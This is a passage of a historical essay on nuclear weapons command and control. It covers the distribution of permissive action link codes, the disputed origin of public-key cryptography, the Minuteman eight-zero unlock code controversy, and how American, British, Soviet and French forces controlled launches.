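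Sandia's tests also left out the management of the codes. Stevens defined adversary simulation for use control as covering only the protective hardware. Anyone who obtained a weapon's code from the people who kept it could therefore unlock the weapon, even if it had passed every test.

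## Who holds the codes and how they reach the weapon

A coded lock gives control of a weapon to whoever has the code. Jerome Wiesner explained this to Kennedy before the first locks went to Europe, in the memorandum attached to the White House directive of June 1962. He wrote that "any echelon of command" could hold the numbers. Even the American custodian beside the weapon could have them, which would return readiness and control to what they had been without locks. Two bombs with identical locks could therefore be under very different control if one needed a number from a distant headquarters and the other needed a number from the guard's own safe.

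Wiesner called delivering the code "a communication and management problem" that could be very simple or very complex, depending on which level of command held the code and whether different weapons had different codes. According to Stevens, Don Cotter and Leon Smith of Sandia worked with American officers in Europe to devise the first system for managing the codes and releasing them once the president gave authorization.

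### The order, the authentication code and the unlock code

The card the president carries, known as the biscuit, shows that a caller is the president or a lawful successor, but it does not unlock any weapon. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president replies with the matching response from the card. If the reply is correct, the command center sends the order directly to the crews in what John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, calls an emergency action message.

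Missile crews check the order against codes in their own safes, and a match means the order is genuine. The crews also need an unlock code, which the command center sends for the attack option the president chose.

| Item | Who has it before an order | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| President's authentication code | The president and the Pentagon's command center | Shows that the person giving the order is the president |
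| Order | Nobody | Tells the crews which attack to carry out |
| Crew's authentication code | The command system and the crew, in a safe | Shows that the order is genuine |
| Unlock code | A headquarters above the crew, unless it has released the code | Operates a PAL or enables a missile |

Bellovin mentions that President Carter's card once went to the cleaners, and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Anyone who found either card could not have used it to unlock a bomb. The more direct risk was that the president might have been unable to prove his identity in an emergency. A stolen unlock code is a different danger, because the lock accepts the right code whether or not anyone has given a genuine order.

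On land-based and submarine missiles, the PALs are already unlocked when an order arrives. Blair and his coauthors explain that technicians unlock them before fitting the warheads to the missiles. The unlock code that the crew waits for enables the missile rather than the warhead.

### From generation to entry

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, issues the launch codes for strategic missiles. People carry the codes and related equipment to each missile base and submarine. For bombs and other weapons with PALs, custodians load the codes using Sandia-designed equipment. The codes at the weapon and at headquarters must match, because a mistake at either end would leave the weapon locked after a valid order.

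Storing the codes far from the weapons keeps the codes from people nearby, but a long list of codes takes time to send. Encryption lets a base store the codes without being able to read them until it receives a key. Bellovin reports that air bases keep PAL codes in encrypted form, and he suggests that the authorization message could contain the decryption key. If so, every weapon at a base could have its own code, and headquarters could make all the codes readable by sending one short key.

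The last step is to enter the code, either through a control box cabled to the weapon or from the cockpit. Battery and charger problems in the 1960s mattered because a control box without power would leave the weapon locked, even if the president had given the order and headquarters had sent the right code.

### Choosing the echelon

Cotter wrote in 1987 that distributing the codes too widely could weaken control, while keeping them in too few places could leave the force unable to fire after an attack. He wrote that planners gave high priority to the force's survival. Bellovin's finding that the codes were "moderately widely distributed, albeit in encrypted form" fits that priority.

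A simple model shows how quickly the two risks change. Suppose that n sites each hold the whole code. An attack destroys each site with probability q, and each site leaks the code in a given year with probability c. If these events are independent, then:

chance that every copy is destroyed = q^n

chance that at least one site leaks = 1 − (1 − c)^n

The table uses invented values of 50 percent for q and 1 percent for c.

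| Arrangement | Chance that an attack leaves no usable code | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 50% | 1% |
| Five sites, each with the whole code | 3% | 5% |
| Twenty sites, each with the whole code | About one in a million | 18% |
| Five sites, each with a part, and any two parts give the code | 19% | 0.1% |

The last arrangement protects the code against both theft and loss better than a single site does. A thief would need parts from two sites, and the owner could lose three sites and still recover the code. Bellovin notes that cryptographers have many ways to share control like this, but he does not say that American PALs use them. The arrangement works only if two surviving sites can communicate, and General Lyman Lemnitzer warned in 1962 that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. A large attack would probably hit many sites at once, so the table's survival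 figures are too optimistic.

### Authority given in advance

Under an arrangement called predelegation, some commanders had the president's permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a new order. This affects who needs the codes. Documents that the National Security Archive obtained show that Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. President Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964, while the government was still installing PALs in Europe.

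That September, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized the rules. Senior commanders could act without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they had to make "every effort" to reach the president that was consistent with preserving their command. If Soviet forces attacked American forces overseas and the commander could not reach the president, or had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attackers. But he could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

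A commander who had the unlock codes in advance, so that he could act if Washington was destroyed, could also use the weapons while the president was alive and reachable, or against a target that his instructions ruled out. The instructions allowed use only against certain targets and in certain circumstances, and a lock cannot check either. Separate codes for different types of weapon could enforce part of these limits, since a headquarters could release the codes for air-defense missiles early and hold back the codes for bombs.

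The locks could also enforce limits on delegation. In December 1958, Eisenhower worried that senior commanders might pass their authority down to others, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. Before PALs, obedience was the main thing stopping a lower commander with usable weapons from acting alone. If only the senior commander held the codes, the lower one would also have to get a code from him.

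### Changing codes after release

A headquarters cannot take back a code it has sent. The recipients can use it until someone changes the code in the weapon or missile. Blair and colleagues consider this a serious weakness in plans for limited nuclear war. A president who ordered a small strike could send a selective unlock code that let crews fire only certain missiles at certain targets. But the president might also want backup strikes ready in case a missile failed or communications broke down, and would then send more codes in advance.

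The broadest choice is a universal unlock code, which lets crews launch all land-based and submarine missiles. If the president then ordered a halt, the crews and command posts would still have the code, so the NSA would have to issue new codes and have them delivered. Changing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for a submarine, which may need days or weeks to return to port.

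Cotter was more optimistic, writing that the code system allowed great flexibility in passing codes and in recalling control during and after a crisis. He may have been thinking of weapons such as bombs in Europe, whose custodians could change the codes on the spot. Even there, relocking a bomb would not restore control if people still knew its code.

Regular rekeying also limits the damage from an unnoticed leak. If custodians change a code once a year, a code stolen at a random time will work for another six months on average. Monthly changes would cut that to about two weeks, but would require twelve times as many visits to each weapon and create twelve times as many chances for a mismatch between the weapon's code and headquarters' records.

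By the 1990s the equipment for managing the codes had become hard to maintain. It had accumulated over 30 to 40 years, with different machines for different weapons and users. Sandia began a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995 and settled on its development plan in 1997. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes nine software and five hardware products. The field equipment fits in a kit the size of a small suitcase, and Sandia and the government's Kansas City Plant supplied enough for fifty kits. One part, a cryptographic processor that looks like a sturdy metal laptop, went to Europe in 1997 because of concerns about the year 2000 computer problem.

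With weapons that support it, the system keeps a new code encrypted all the way to the weapon. The custodian who changes the code doesn't need to learn it, so one fewer person could leak it. The system entered service in Europe in November 2001, and Sandia planned to replace the remaining equipment for all American military and nuclear agency users by early 2004.

### The public-key cryptography claim

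Some cryptographers have credited Kennedy's order with the invention of public-key cryptography, which most secure internet connections now depend on. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. Peterson (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed without offering evidence that the agency had it a decade earlier.

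The connection between PALs and public-key cryptography comes from a 1993 event that Diffie organized for the retirement of Gustavus Simmons, who had led Sandia's attacks on its own protective systems. At the event, James Frazer, a retired NSA cryptographer, said that NSAM 160 was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography, and Simmons nodded vigorously. But about five minutes earlier, Simmons had told the audience that he learned of the technique from Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. So his agreement is weak evidence about what the NSA had invented in the 1960s, unless someone at the agency told him later.

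The claim is plausible because public-key cryptography can solve a problem in nuclear command. With conventional cryptography, the sender and receiver share a secret, so a crew that can check an order may also be able to forge one. With a public-key digital signature, the sender signs the order with a private key, and the crew checks it with a public key that cannot produce signatures. The lock itself doesn't need public-key cryptography. Karn (1997) wrote in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* that "conventional encryption would work just fine" for a design in which the unlock code decrypts the weapon's firing data.

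After the 1993 event, the cryptographer Matt Blaze asked the Kennedy Library for the memorandum. Bellovin (1999), in *The name of "RSA"*, wrote that nothing in the declassified portion supported Frazer's claim. But he found one suggestive sentence between two large deletions, in which Wiesner said the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use" by the forces holding the weapons. Bellovin wondered whether "deter" meant that investigators could later prove who had given an order, which would require something like a digital signature.

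A fuller copy of the memorandum, now public, makes this reading unlikely. The text just before the sentence is about who should hold the numbers, and the text just after it is about legal requirements and reliability. Wiesner had in mind the electromechanical and combination locks that were ready for production. When several people know the same short number, no one can prove from the number alone which of them used it. He came closest to the later invention when he mentioned managing the numbers through "coding procedures", but he did not propose a new kind of cryptography.

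The strongest evidence against the claim is a secret NSA lecture from 1981. The speaker said that a British colleague had the idea five years before researchers outside government published it, and that the NSA and the British had been studying it ever since. That puts the invention in the early 1970s, about a decade after Kennedy's order. The NSA had not adopted the technique, partly because nobody could be sure that the underlying mathematical problem would remain hard.

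The lecture also raises the problem that an impostor could send a message in someone else's name, but it does not offer digital signatures, the standard solution. This omission is evidence against Bellovin's other suggestion, that the NSA invented signatures to authenticate nuclear orders, though the agency might have kept such work out of a general lecture.

Another objection in the lecture is that even a short message would need a key of about 1,000 bits. Bellovin notes that one radio system for reaching submerged submarines sends only one bit a minute. At that rate, 1,000 bits would take almost 17 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for a six-digit code.

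Bellovin concluded in 2004 that it was "unclear" whether the problem of controlling nuclear weapons had led to public-key cryptography. He did not have the fuller text of the NSA lectures in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a series that began with Boak (1973), because the government released it only in 2015. NSA historians now credit Diffie and Hellman, who worked outside the agency. Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that their 1976 paper introduced both public-key cryptography and digital signatures. Frazer may have been remembering classified work on distributing PAL codes, but no public document shows that this work produced public-key cryptography.

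## The Minuteman unlock code of eight zeros

In February 2004 Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, claimed that the unlock code for the Minuteman missiles he once controlled had been 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force denied this to Congress ten years later, and Blair replied with extracts from Air Force manuals. The documents strongly support his main point that before 1977 crews could unlock their missiles without a code from outside, but they are less clear about whether the code was eight zeros.

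### The claim and the denial

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recalled a conversation from the month before with Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense while the Minuteman force grew to 1,000 missiles. McNamara said he had personally made sure the missiles got special locks, which he considered essential for preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied. "Who the hell authorized that?"

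Blair wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force, had quietly set the locks to zeros to get around the safeguard. The launch checklist required his crew to check the locking panel to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed in any digit other than zero. The check therefore protected against a failed launch but did nothing to prevent an unauthorized one.

The story spread widely only in December 2013, through articles such as Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013). The House Armed Services Committee then asked whether the Air Force had really used an eight-zero code from 1962 to 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer, that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile. (Blair's quotation of the same sentence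 has "enable or launch".)

Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) summarizes more of the Air Force's response to Congress. The Air Force said that a launch takes two separate processes. The crew first enables the missile, and two launch centers then command it to launch, using codes that the centers do not store. This describes the system after 1977, but Congress had asked about earlier years. Blair (2015) complained that the Air Force had shown Congress a picture of the newer panel without mentioning that the hardware and the procedure had changed.

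Blair was not a neutral witness, since he had founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, and wrote bitterly about the Air Force's honesty. But he had operated the equipment himself, and the National Security Archive (2019) calls him the most "well-informed" critic of plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack. His reply also relies on documents that others can check.

### What the manuals show

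A Minuteman missile must be enabled before it can recognize a launch command, so if the crew turns its launch keys first, nothing happens. In a manual revised in June 1973, the panel for enabling the missiles had eight thumbwheels (small numbered dials) and a triangular switch. The manual's instructions were to keep the wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". A crew member enabled the missiles by turning the switch 45 degrees at step 5 of the launch checklist, which had no step for entering a code.

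A manual revised in March 1978 requires a crew member to set the wheels to an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair wrote that no earlier manual in the series, going back to 1962, had mentioned unlock codes.

According to SAC's declassified history for 1977, a program called Rivet Save required SAC to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". An LCC, or launch control center, is the underground bunker where a crew works. SAC then installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only with an unlock code, which the crew would receive in the launch order.

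| | Before Rivet Save | After Rivet Save |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setting of the thumbwheels | 00000000 | P7P7P7P7P7P7 |
| What the crew did to enable the missiles | Turned a switch | Entered an unlock code, then turned a switch |
| Where the code was before an order | In the launch center | Outside the launch center |

The normal setting of the wheels proves little by itself, because the zeros could have been just a resting position. The 1978 manual also gives a normal setting, P7P7P7P7P7P7, which was clearly not the unlock code because the crew had to replace it. The old checklist is better evidence because it had no step for moving the wheels, so they would still have been at zero when the crew turned the switch. Blair wrote that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the wheels were at zero.

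The 1973 manual also covers a different missile (the Minuteman II) from the 1978 manual (the Minuteman III), so a difference between them could reflect the equipment rather than a change over time. SAC's history describes the change directly, which removes most of this doubt.

However, the same documents suggest that the missiles may have needed something other than zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to send to the missile. SAC's history refers to an enable code that SAC had to remove from the launch center, which would have been unnecessary if the code were eight zeros that every crew knew. Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, explains in *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2019) that a decoder inside each missile checked the enable message. At every crew change, the officers examined tamper-revealing seals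 on the launch center's coded components, including the enable panel. These precautions would make sense if the panel contained a secret, although Cannon's description covers several decades of equipment and may not match the panel of 1973.

The old panel may have stored a secret code and sent it whenever someone turned the switch with the wheels at zero. This explanation fits all the evidence, but no public document confirms it. If it is right, the Air Force's denial was literally true, because the missiles never accepted eight zeros as their code. Blair would have been wrong about the number, but still right that the lock did not require the crew to know a secret code, because the panel would send it for them.

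If the zeros really were the code, the problem was that SAC had left the crew with everything needed to enable the missiles. A random code would have been harder to guess, since eight digits allow 100 million combinations, but it would have protected the missiles no better if it had been printed on the checklist.

*MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, says that before 1977 underground crews needed no unlock codes to launch a strategic missile. This claim doesn't depend on whether the code was eight zeros. The manuals and SAC's history support it, and nothing in the reported denial contradicts it.

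Blair's reply to the Air Force also covered accidents. The 1962 crew manual warned that a certain alarm meant about half of the launch conditions had been met, and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. Crews could hold off the countdown for about two hours and forty minutes by calibrating the missile. The manual's warning is a good reason to distrust the Air Force's early claims that Minuteman was perfectly safe, but it is not evidence about codes.

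### A lock on the missile

Many accounts treat the zeros as the code for a permissive action link (PAL), and Blair encouraged this by putting the term in the subtitle of his 2004 column. A few months later, Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused a PAL, which is part of the warhead, with a lock on the missile.

Blair had some basis for using the term PAL, because the official definition includes devices that prevent launching. But by 2014 he was making the same distinction as Bellovin, agreeing with Schlosser that the switch "unlocked the missile, not the warhead". His evidence therefore does not apply to the codes for the bombs and warheads in Europe.

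The missile's enable system was the only coded lock that could stop the crew of a missile on alert from launching it, because technicians unlock a warhead's PAL before they mount it. Blair described a similar arrangement on bombers. Bombs in storage had working PALs, but crews unlocked them when loading the bombs onto alert aircraft and relied instead on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay.

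### When the zeros began and who chose them

In popular versions of the story, the zeros lasted nearly twenty years, which is very unlikely. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons for NATO, not missiles in the United States. In August 1963, when Minuteman missiles had been on alert for about ten months, the Department of Defense had not decided whether to fit them with permissive action links.

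The first launch centers had no code to set. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018) describes the Minuteman I enable panel, which had ten toggle switches, one for each missile. The panel sent a continuous tone to each silo, which stayed in a safe condition as long as it received the tone. Flipping a missile's switch stopped the tone to its silo. The Air Force replaced this equipment in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

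The 1973 manual revised one issued in June 1969. The use of zeros is therefore well documented for the early 1970s, when Blair served, and may have begun a few years earlier at some bases. Blair's statement that the code stayed at zero "during the height of the nuclear crises of the Cold War" cannot be true of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

The setting also appeared in an Air Force manual, so it was official rather than a shortcut that one crew or base had invented. But neither the manuals nor the passage Blair quoted from SAC's history shows who chose the zeros or why. Blair blamed SAC's headquarters in Omaha without citing an order, a date or a person. McNamara's shock suggests he had not approved the arrangement, though he was recalling events from more than thirty years before.

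Blair favored the explanation that SAC worried much more about failing to launch in a war than about an unauthorized launch. If an attack cut communications, the crews might never receive a code. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist quoted in Commonplace Facts, reviewed Blair's information and agreed that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards for this reason. General Lyman Lemnitzer had raised the same objection to the locks in Europe, and Wiesner's point that the code could be sent with the launch order applied to the Minuteman too. SAC adopted this solution in 1977, and Blair noted that the whole order, including the unlock code, was no longer than a tweet.

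Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* gives a second explanation, that SAC resented McNamara's close civilian supervision and set the code to zeros on "all 50" missiles almost as soon as he left. The timing is possible, since McNamara left office in early 1968. But the force had 1,000 missiles, and such a basic mistake makes the rest of the story hard to trust. Gizmodo's version is not independent support, because it repeats the same passage word for word.

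Bellovin (2025) wrote in *When your security is too secure* that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted the military. This resentment helps explain the hostility to PALs in the early 1960s, but it explains less well why the setting was still in the manual in 1973, ten years after Kennedy's death.

Bellovin also argued that the missile lock was meant to control launch crews, not senior officers, who had access to the code numbers. Before the lock was added, the main technical protection had been a pair of keys, placed several meters apart, that two people had to turn within seconds of each other. Bellovin had read that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both. If the lock was supposed to fix this weakness, a code known to every crew defeated its purpose. Senior officers may not have seen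 it that way, since they could still rely on the two-person rule and the need for the crew at a second launch center to agree.

Some of the most serious worries about unauthorized use concerned General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964. "I used to worry that General Power was not stable," one of his colleagues said. *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2006) attributes the remark to Lauris Norstad and describes him as Power's deputy. Other accounts attribute it to General Horace Wade, who served under Power. Wade is much more likely, because Norstad was NATO's supreme commander in Europe for most of those years.

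According to Blair, Power believed "without question" that he could order a launch himself if he lost contact with Kennedy. Kennedy had neither renewed nor revoked the advance permission that Eisenhower had given senior commanders. A lock whose codes came from SAC's headquarters would have stopped a launch crew from acting alone, but it would not have stopped Power.

### Real codes and sleeping crews

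SAC finally took the enable code out of the launch centers because it wanted to save money on crews. Before 1977, each site needed two crews at a time because both officers on duty underground were supposed to stay awake. Officers worked underground in blocks of eight or twelve hours and rested on the surface in between, and a tour could last forty hours. Craig Manson, a former launch officer, told the National Park Service that this schedule was "really draining physiologically".

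Rivet Save cut the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion. A single crew stayed underground for 24 hours, and one officer could sleep while the other kept watch. At Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, the new shifts began in July 1977, which fits the date in SAC's history.

Letting one officer sleep left the other alone with the launch equipment for hours at a time, which the two-person rule was meant to prevent. SAC had reportedly set the lock to zeros because it might interfere with a launch. It now began to use the lock properly, with a code that neither officer had, to make up for the missing second person. Blair wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the missiles had gone years without the protection of either the code or the two-person rule.

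Blair's part in the change is uncertain. After he left the Air Force in 1974, he urged it, first by letter and then through members of Congress, to consider what terrorists could do if they seized a launch center. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article recommending that the Air Force activate the locks. His 2004 column mentions the activation right after the article, and Bellovin credits him with it. But SAC had about a hundred launch centers, and it must have begun planning their new panels well before the article appeared. Blair's earlier letters may have had some influence. The staffing plan is the only cause that a SAC document supports, and Blair emphasized it in 2015.

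The new codes also addressed the threat he had written about. Before 1977, terrorists who captured a launch center would have found the means to enable its missiles inside. Afterward, even a crew under threat could not have given them the unlock code.

### Enabling and launching a missile today

Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the missile wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, is the Air Force's public account of the current system. U.S. Strategic Command and the NSA provide the codes for the Minuteman III. One of the wing's code controllers compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol.

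To launch a missile, the crew sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote. The two officers turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which takes all four of their hands. The missile launches after it receives votes from two separate crews. *Death from below* (2025), by a reporter who tried the procedure in a simulator at the base, describes the same steps, including the arrival of the unlock codes. Requiring two votes keeps one disloyal crew from launching a missile. Because each missile is connected to several launch centers, the other crews can also override one that tries to block a valid order.

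"One crew can't launch by themselves," the code controller told Wiese. Blair described an exception, in which a single crew's vote starts a timer of at least thirty minutes and the squadron's fifty missiles launch when it runs out unless another crew vetoes the vote. This allows the force to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the squadron's other four launch centers. Both accounts may be right about normal conditions, when the other crews would be alive to cast a veto. The exception is less dangerous than it was before 1977, because a disloyal crew would now need the unlock code for its vote to have any effect.

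An aircraft can also launch the missiles by radio if the crews on the ground are dead or compromised. According to Cannon, the airborne crew's control is restricted until the ground crews allow it or the silos lose contact with their launch centers.

Crews test the system every day. To check that a missile can be enabled, they send a test code that moves its decoder to just short of the armed position. If the decoder arms or stops in the wrong place, the missile's guidance shuts down and it cannot launch. To test the command that blocks a launch, they send the real code, since the worst it can do is keep a missile in its silo. The officers still take turns sleeping between these duties, according to a 2013 article in the Air Force magazine Airman.

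## Nuclear forces that did without coded locks

Minuteman crews lost the ability to launch on their own in 1977, but American ballistic-missile submarine crews kept it until about 1997. British submarines still go to sea with everything their crews need to fire. The Soviet Union used codes, but it also divided control among organizations that could check one another.

### The Navy's case

A submarine on patrol stays hidden partly by staying silent, and seawater blocks most radio signals, so headquarters can't count on reaching it quickly or getting a reply. The U.S. Naval Institute (1988) published a warning that accurate Soviet missiles could threaten some of the shore stations that pass messages to submarines, and that the communication links also had engineering weaknesses. If a launch required a code from shore, an enemy might be able to prevent it by cutting off communications, without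 having to find the submarine.

The Navy also had less reason to fear theft. No foreign force had custody of its missiles, and a thief would have had to seize a submerged submarine. Holifield had made a similar point in 1962, when he objected to putting locks on weapons aboard American ships.

The remaining danger was the crew, so the Navy required several people to take part in a launch. According to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of launch procedures in nuclear-armed states, the captain and the executive officer open a double safe, each with his own combination. The safe holds the "fire control" key and a card for checking that the order is genuine. The launch then takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

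The argument about communications is weaker than it looks, because the whole system depended on a positive command from the president or a successor, according to the same 1988 article. Wiesner's point that a code could travel with the order therefore applied to submarines too. A lock would have caused a new failure mainly if a damaged message let the crew recognize the order but not read the code, or if the codes on shore and on board did not match.

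Isolation protects a submarine against thieves, but it also makes a disloyal crew harder for outsiders to notice or stop. Requiring four people for a launch helps most if they decide independently. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to take part in an unauthorized launch. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four are willing is one in a trillion. But if a captain with the same one-in-a-thousand chance could persuade or deceive the other three half the time, the risk is one in 2,000. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because officers on a submarine have the same commander, the same training and a single source of outside news.

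### The reviews of the early 1990s

In 1992 a federal advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, finished reviewing safeguards against accidental and unauthorized nuclear use. Most of its findings are still secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the released parts. Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney had asked the committee whether coded control devices on sea-based weapons were desirable and feasible, and one of its working groups considered electronic locks for every nuclear weapon system at sea. The committee also looked at devices that could destroy a missile after launch.

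By then the Soviet Union had collapsed. The committee thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and it worried more about proliferation and unpredictable events. That weakened the case for crews being able to fire without help from shore, because such an attack was what would most likely cut them off.

Two years later, the Pentagon's own review decided that all American nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", should have coded control devices by 1997 (*DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force*, 1994). It also recommended better locks for Minuteman III missiles and B-52 bombers. NTI dates the completion of the submarine work to 1996 or 1997, and Lewis and Tertrais date it to about 1997. The Department of Defense manual of December 1996 fits the later date, since it lists coded systems for land-based missiles, bombs and cruise missiles, including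 cruise missiles on submarines, but none for submarine-launched ballistic missiles. There is little public information about whether the Pentagon ever adopted the devices for destroying missiles in flight.

The new system, called the Trident Coded Control Device, prevents the crew from launching without a coded order from outside the submarine. Like the lock on Minuteman, it blocks the launch and does not lock the warhead. It is unclear from public descriptions whether the code acts on the fire-control equipment or on the crew's access to the key.

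As far as outsiders can tell, the lock has added little delay. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, estimates that submarine missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived. But the lock offers no protection once a crew has the codes. Blair and colleagues note that a submarine can pause after firing one missile and resume later without repeating the whole checklist. If the president had sent codes for further strikes, carrying them out would take "little more than the turn of a key".

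### Britain's bicycle-lock key

In November 2007 the BBC program *Newsnight* reported that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had armed its nuclear bombs by turning a small metal key, like the key to a bicycle lock. Smith (2007) writes in *British nukes were protected by bike locks* that the RAF used these keys until 1998, when Britain retired the last of the bombs. The bombs were WE177s, which had entered service in 1966.

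A key can separate custody of a weapon from the ability to use it only if the key is kept away from the bomb. Headquarters can't send a metal key by radio, so a crew on alert must have it nearby. Keys are also easy to copy, and a simple lock won't stop a thief with tools for long. According to accounts of the program, such as one from the socialist news site WSWS (2007), the bomb itself had no other security. If so, Britain relied on guards and its rules for handing over weapons. These were British bombs under British officers, so Britain did not face the problem of allied custody that had led the United States to develop PALs.

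*Newsnight* also reported that British submarine commanders could launch Trident missiles without a code from the government. Twelve years earlier, in March 1995, Lord Kennet had asked in Parliament whether British Trident missiles would have coded control devices like the American ones, and whether Britain could verify that any such devices were under its exclusive control. The minister, Lord Henley, declined to discuss the arrangements and said only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard (1995)). A country that buys American missiles has reason to be wary of American locks if it can't verify that it alone controls them.

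AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports that the Ministry of Defence, in a fuller reply to the BBC, called PAL-type safeguards "not relevant". The ministry argued that a launch required a coordinated effort by key individuals among a crew of 150, and that the command on board would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. This defense depends on trusting the officers, as a group, to check an order honestly and refuse to act without one. The United States Navy had stopped relying on the same argument ten years earlier for submarines carrying the same type of missile.

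Gower (2019) gives a better explanation in *United Kingdom*, writing that British Trident has no PALs, "either physical or electronic", because of the policy of last resort. Gower is a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on nuclear command at the Ministry of Defence.

### The letter in the safe

Britain is small, and planners feared that a single attack could kill the prime minister and every deputy, leaving nobody to order retaliation. Each prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, with instructions for that case. Officials have given prime ministers options that include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under allied command. A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks to establish that the government is gone.

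A last-resort instruction to retaliate is very hard to combine with a code held on shore, because nobody would be left to send the code. Britain could put the code in the same safe as the letter, but that would restrain the crew about as little as the code that SAC used to leave in its launch centers.

Britain does without coded locks mainly because an attack might kill everyone entitled to send a firing message, rather than because its communications are poor. Gower says that the communications system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than fifty years, and that at least one transmission path could survive a devastating attack.

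The procedure for an ordinary launch resembles the American one. Pairs of operators handle the prime minister's message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. The firing equipment is also on board. In March 2025, the crew of HMS Vanguard showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer where they keep the launch key (The Japan Times, 2025).

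Britain has reduced the risk in other ways since the Cold War. The missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994, and the submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. But the crew can load targets from information already on board, so these measures would slow an ordered launch but would not stop a crew from firing without orders.

### Soviet and Russian controls

Soviet leaders separated the right to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. In Bruce Blair's summary, quoted by Lewis and Tertrais, the president and the defense minister had the right to order an attack, while the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces together had the ability to carry it out. At least until the early 1990s, the General Staff and those commanders each had to send a different code to the units. In Russia today, the president, defense minister and chief of the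 General Staff prepare the authorization together, and the General Staff holds the launch codes. It is unclear whether the minister or the chief could block a president who wanted to proceed.

Another organization, the defense ministry's 12th GUMO directorate, guards the warheads for land and air forces. It reports to the minister rather than to the missile or air commanders. If it releases warheads only on a separate order, an air force general with loyal pilots would still have no nuclear bombs without that order. Public sources don't show whether it requires one.

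StrategyPage's *Footballs, Biscuits And Irrational Opponents* (2018) adds that Soviet submarines carried what were in effect secret police representatives, whose main job was to ensure that the missiles were used only as Moscow ordered. StrategyPage is a military news site and a weak source on this, but the design makes sense. Four naval officers may all follow their captain, but an officer who has different superiors and whose career depends on reporting disloyalty is less likely to do so. The main weakness is that the two organizations can still conspire, and a watcher can also obstruct a valid order.

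Less is known about the technical blocks. Lewis and Tertrais list Russia, the United States, France and Pakistan among the countries known to have coded controls on missiles or warheads, but do not describe the devices. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, also says Russia has PALs and thinks it would probably remove these barriers when it mobilized its forces. If he is right, the locks protect mostly against misuse in peacetime.

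Moscow also had to plan for the death of its leaders. Its Perimetr system lets officers launch rockets that broadcast the attack order to the surviving forces, but only if the leadership has switched the system on, nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian territory, and all contact with the political and military authorities has been lost. Britain gave the means of retaliation to each submarine crew in advance, whereas Perimetr keeps the decision with a small group on land. Perimetr could therefore in principle work with locked weapons if the rockets also transmitted the codes.

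France uses separate chains of command more formally. One chain carries out the president's order, and a security chain verifies it. The security chain usually includes a special unit of the Gendarmerie, a military police force. As of 2019, China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, possibly under separate commands. Storing them apart is a strong control on land, but a submarine on patrol has to carry its missiles with the warheads already fitted.

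### Why the choices differed

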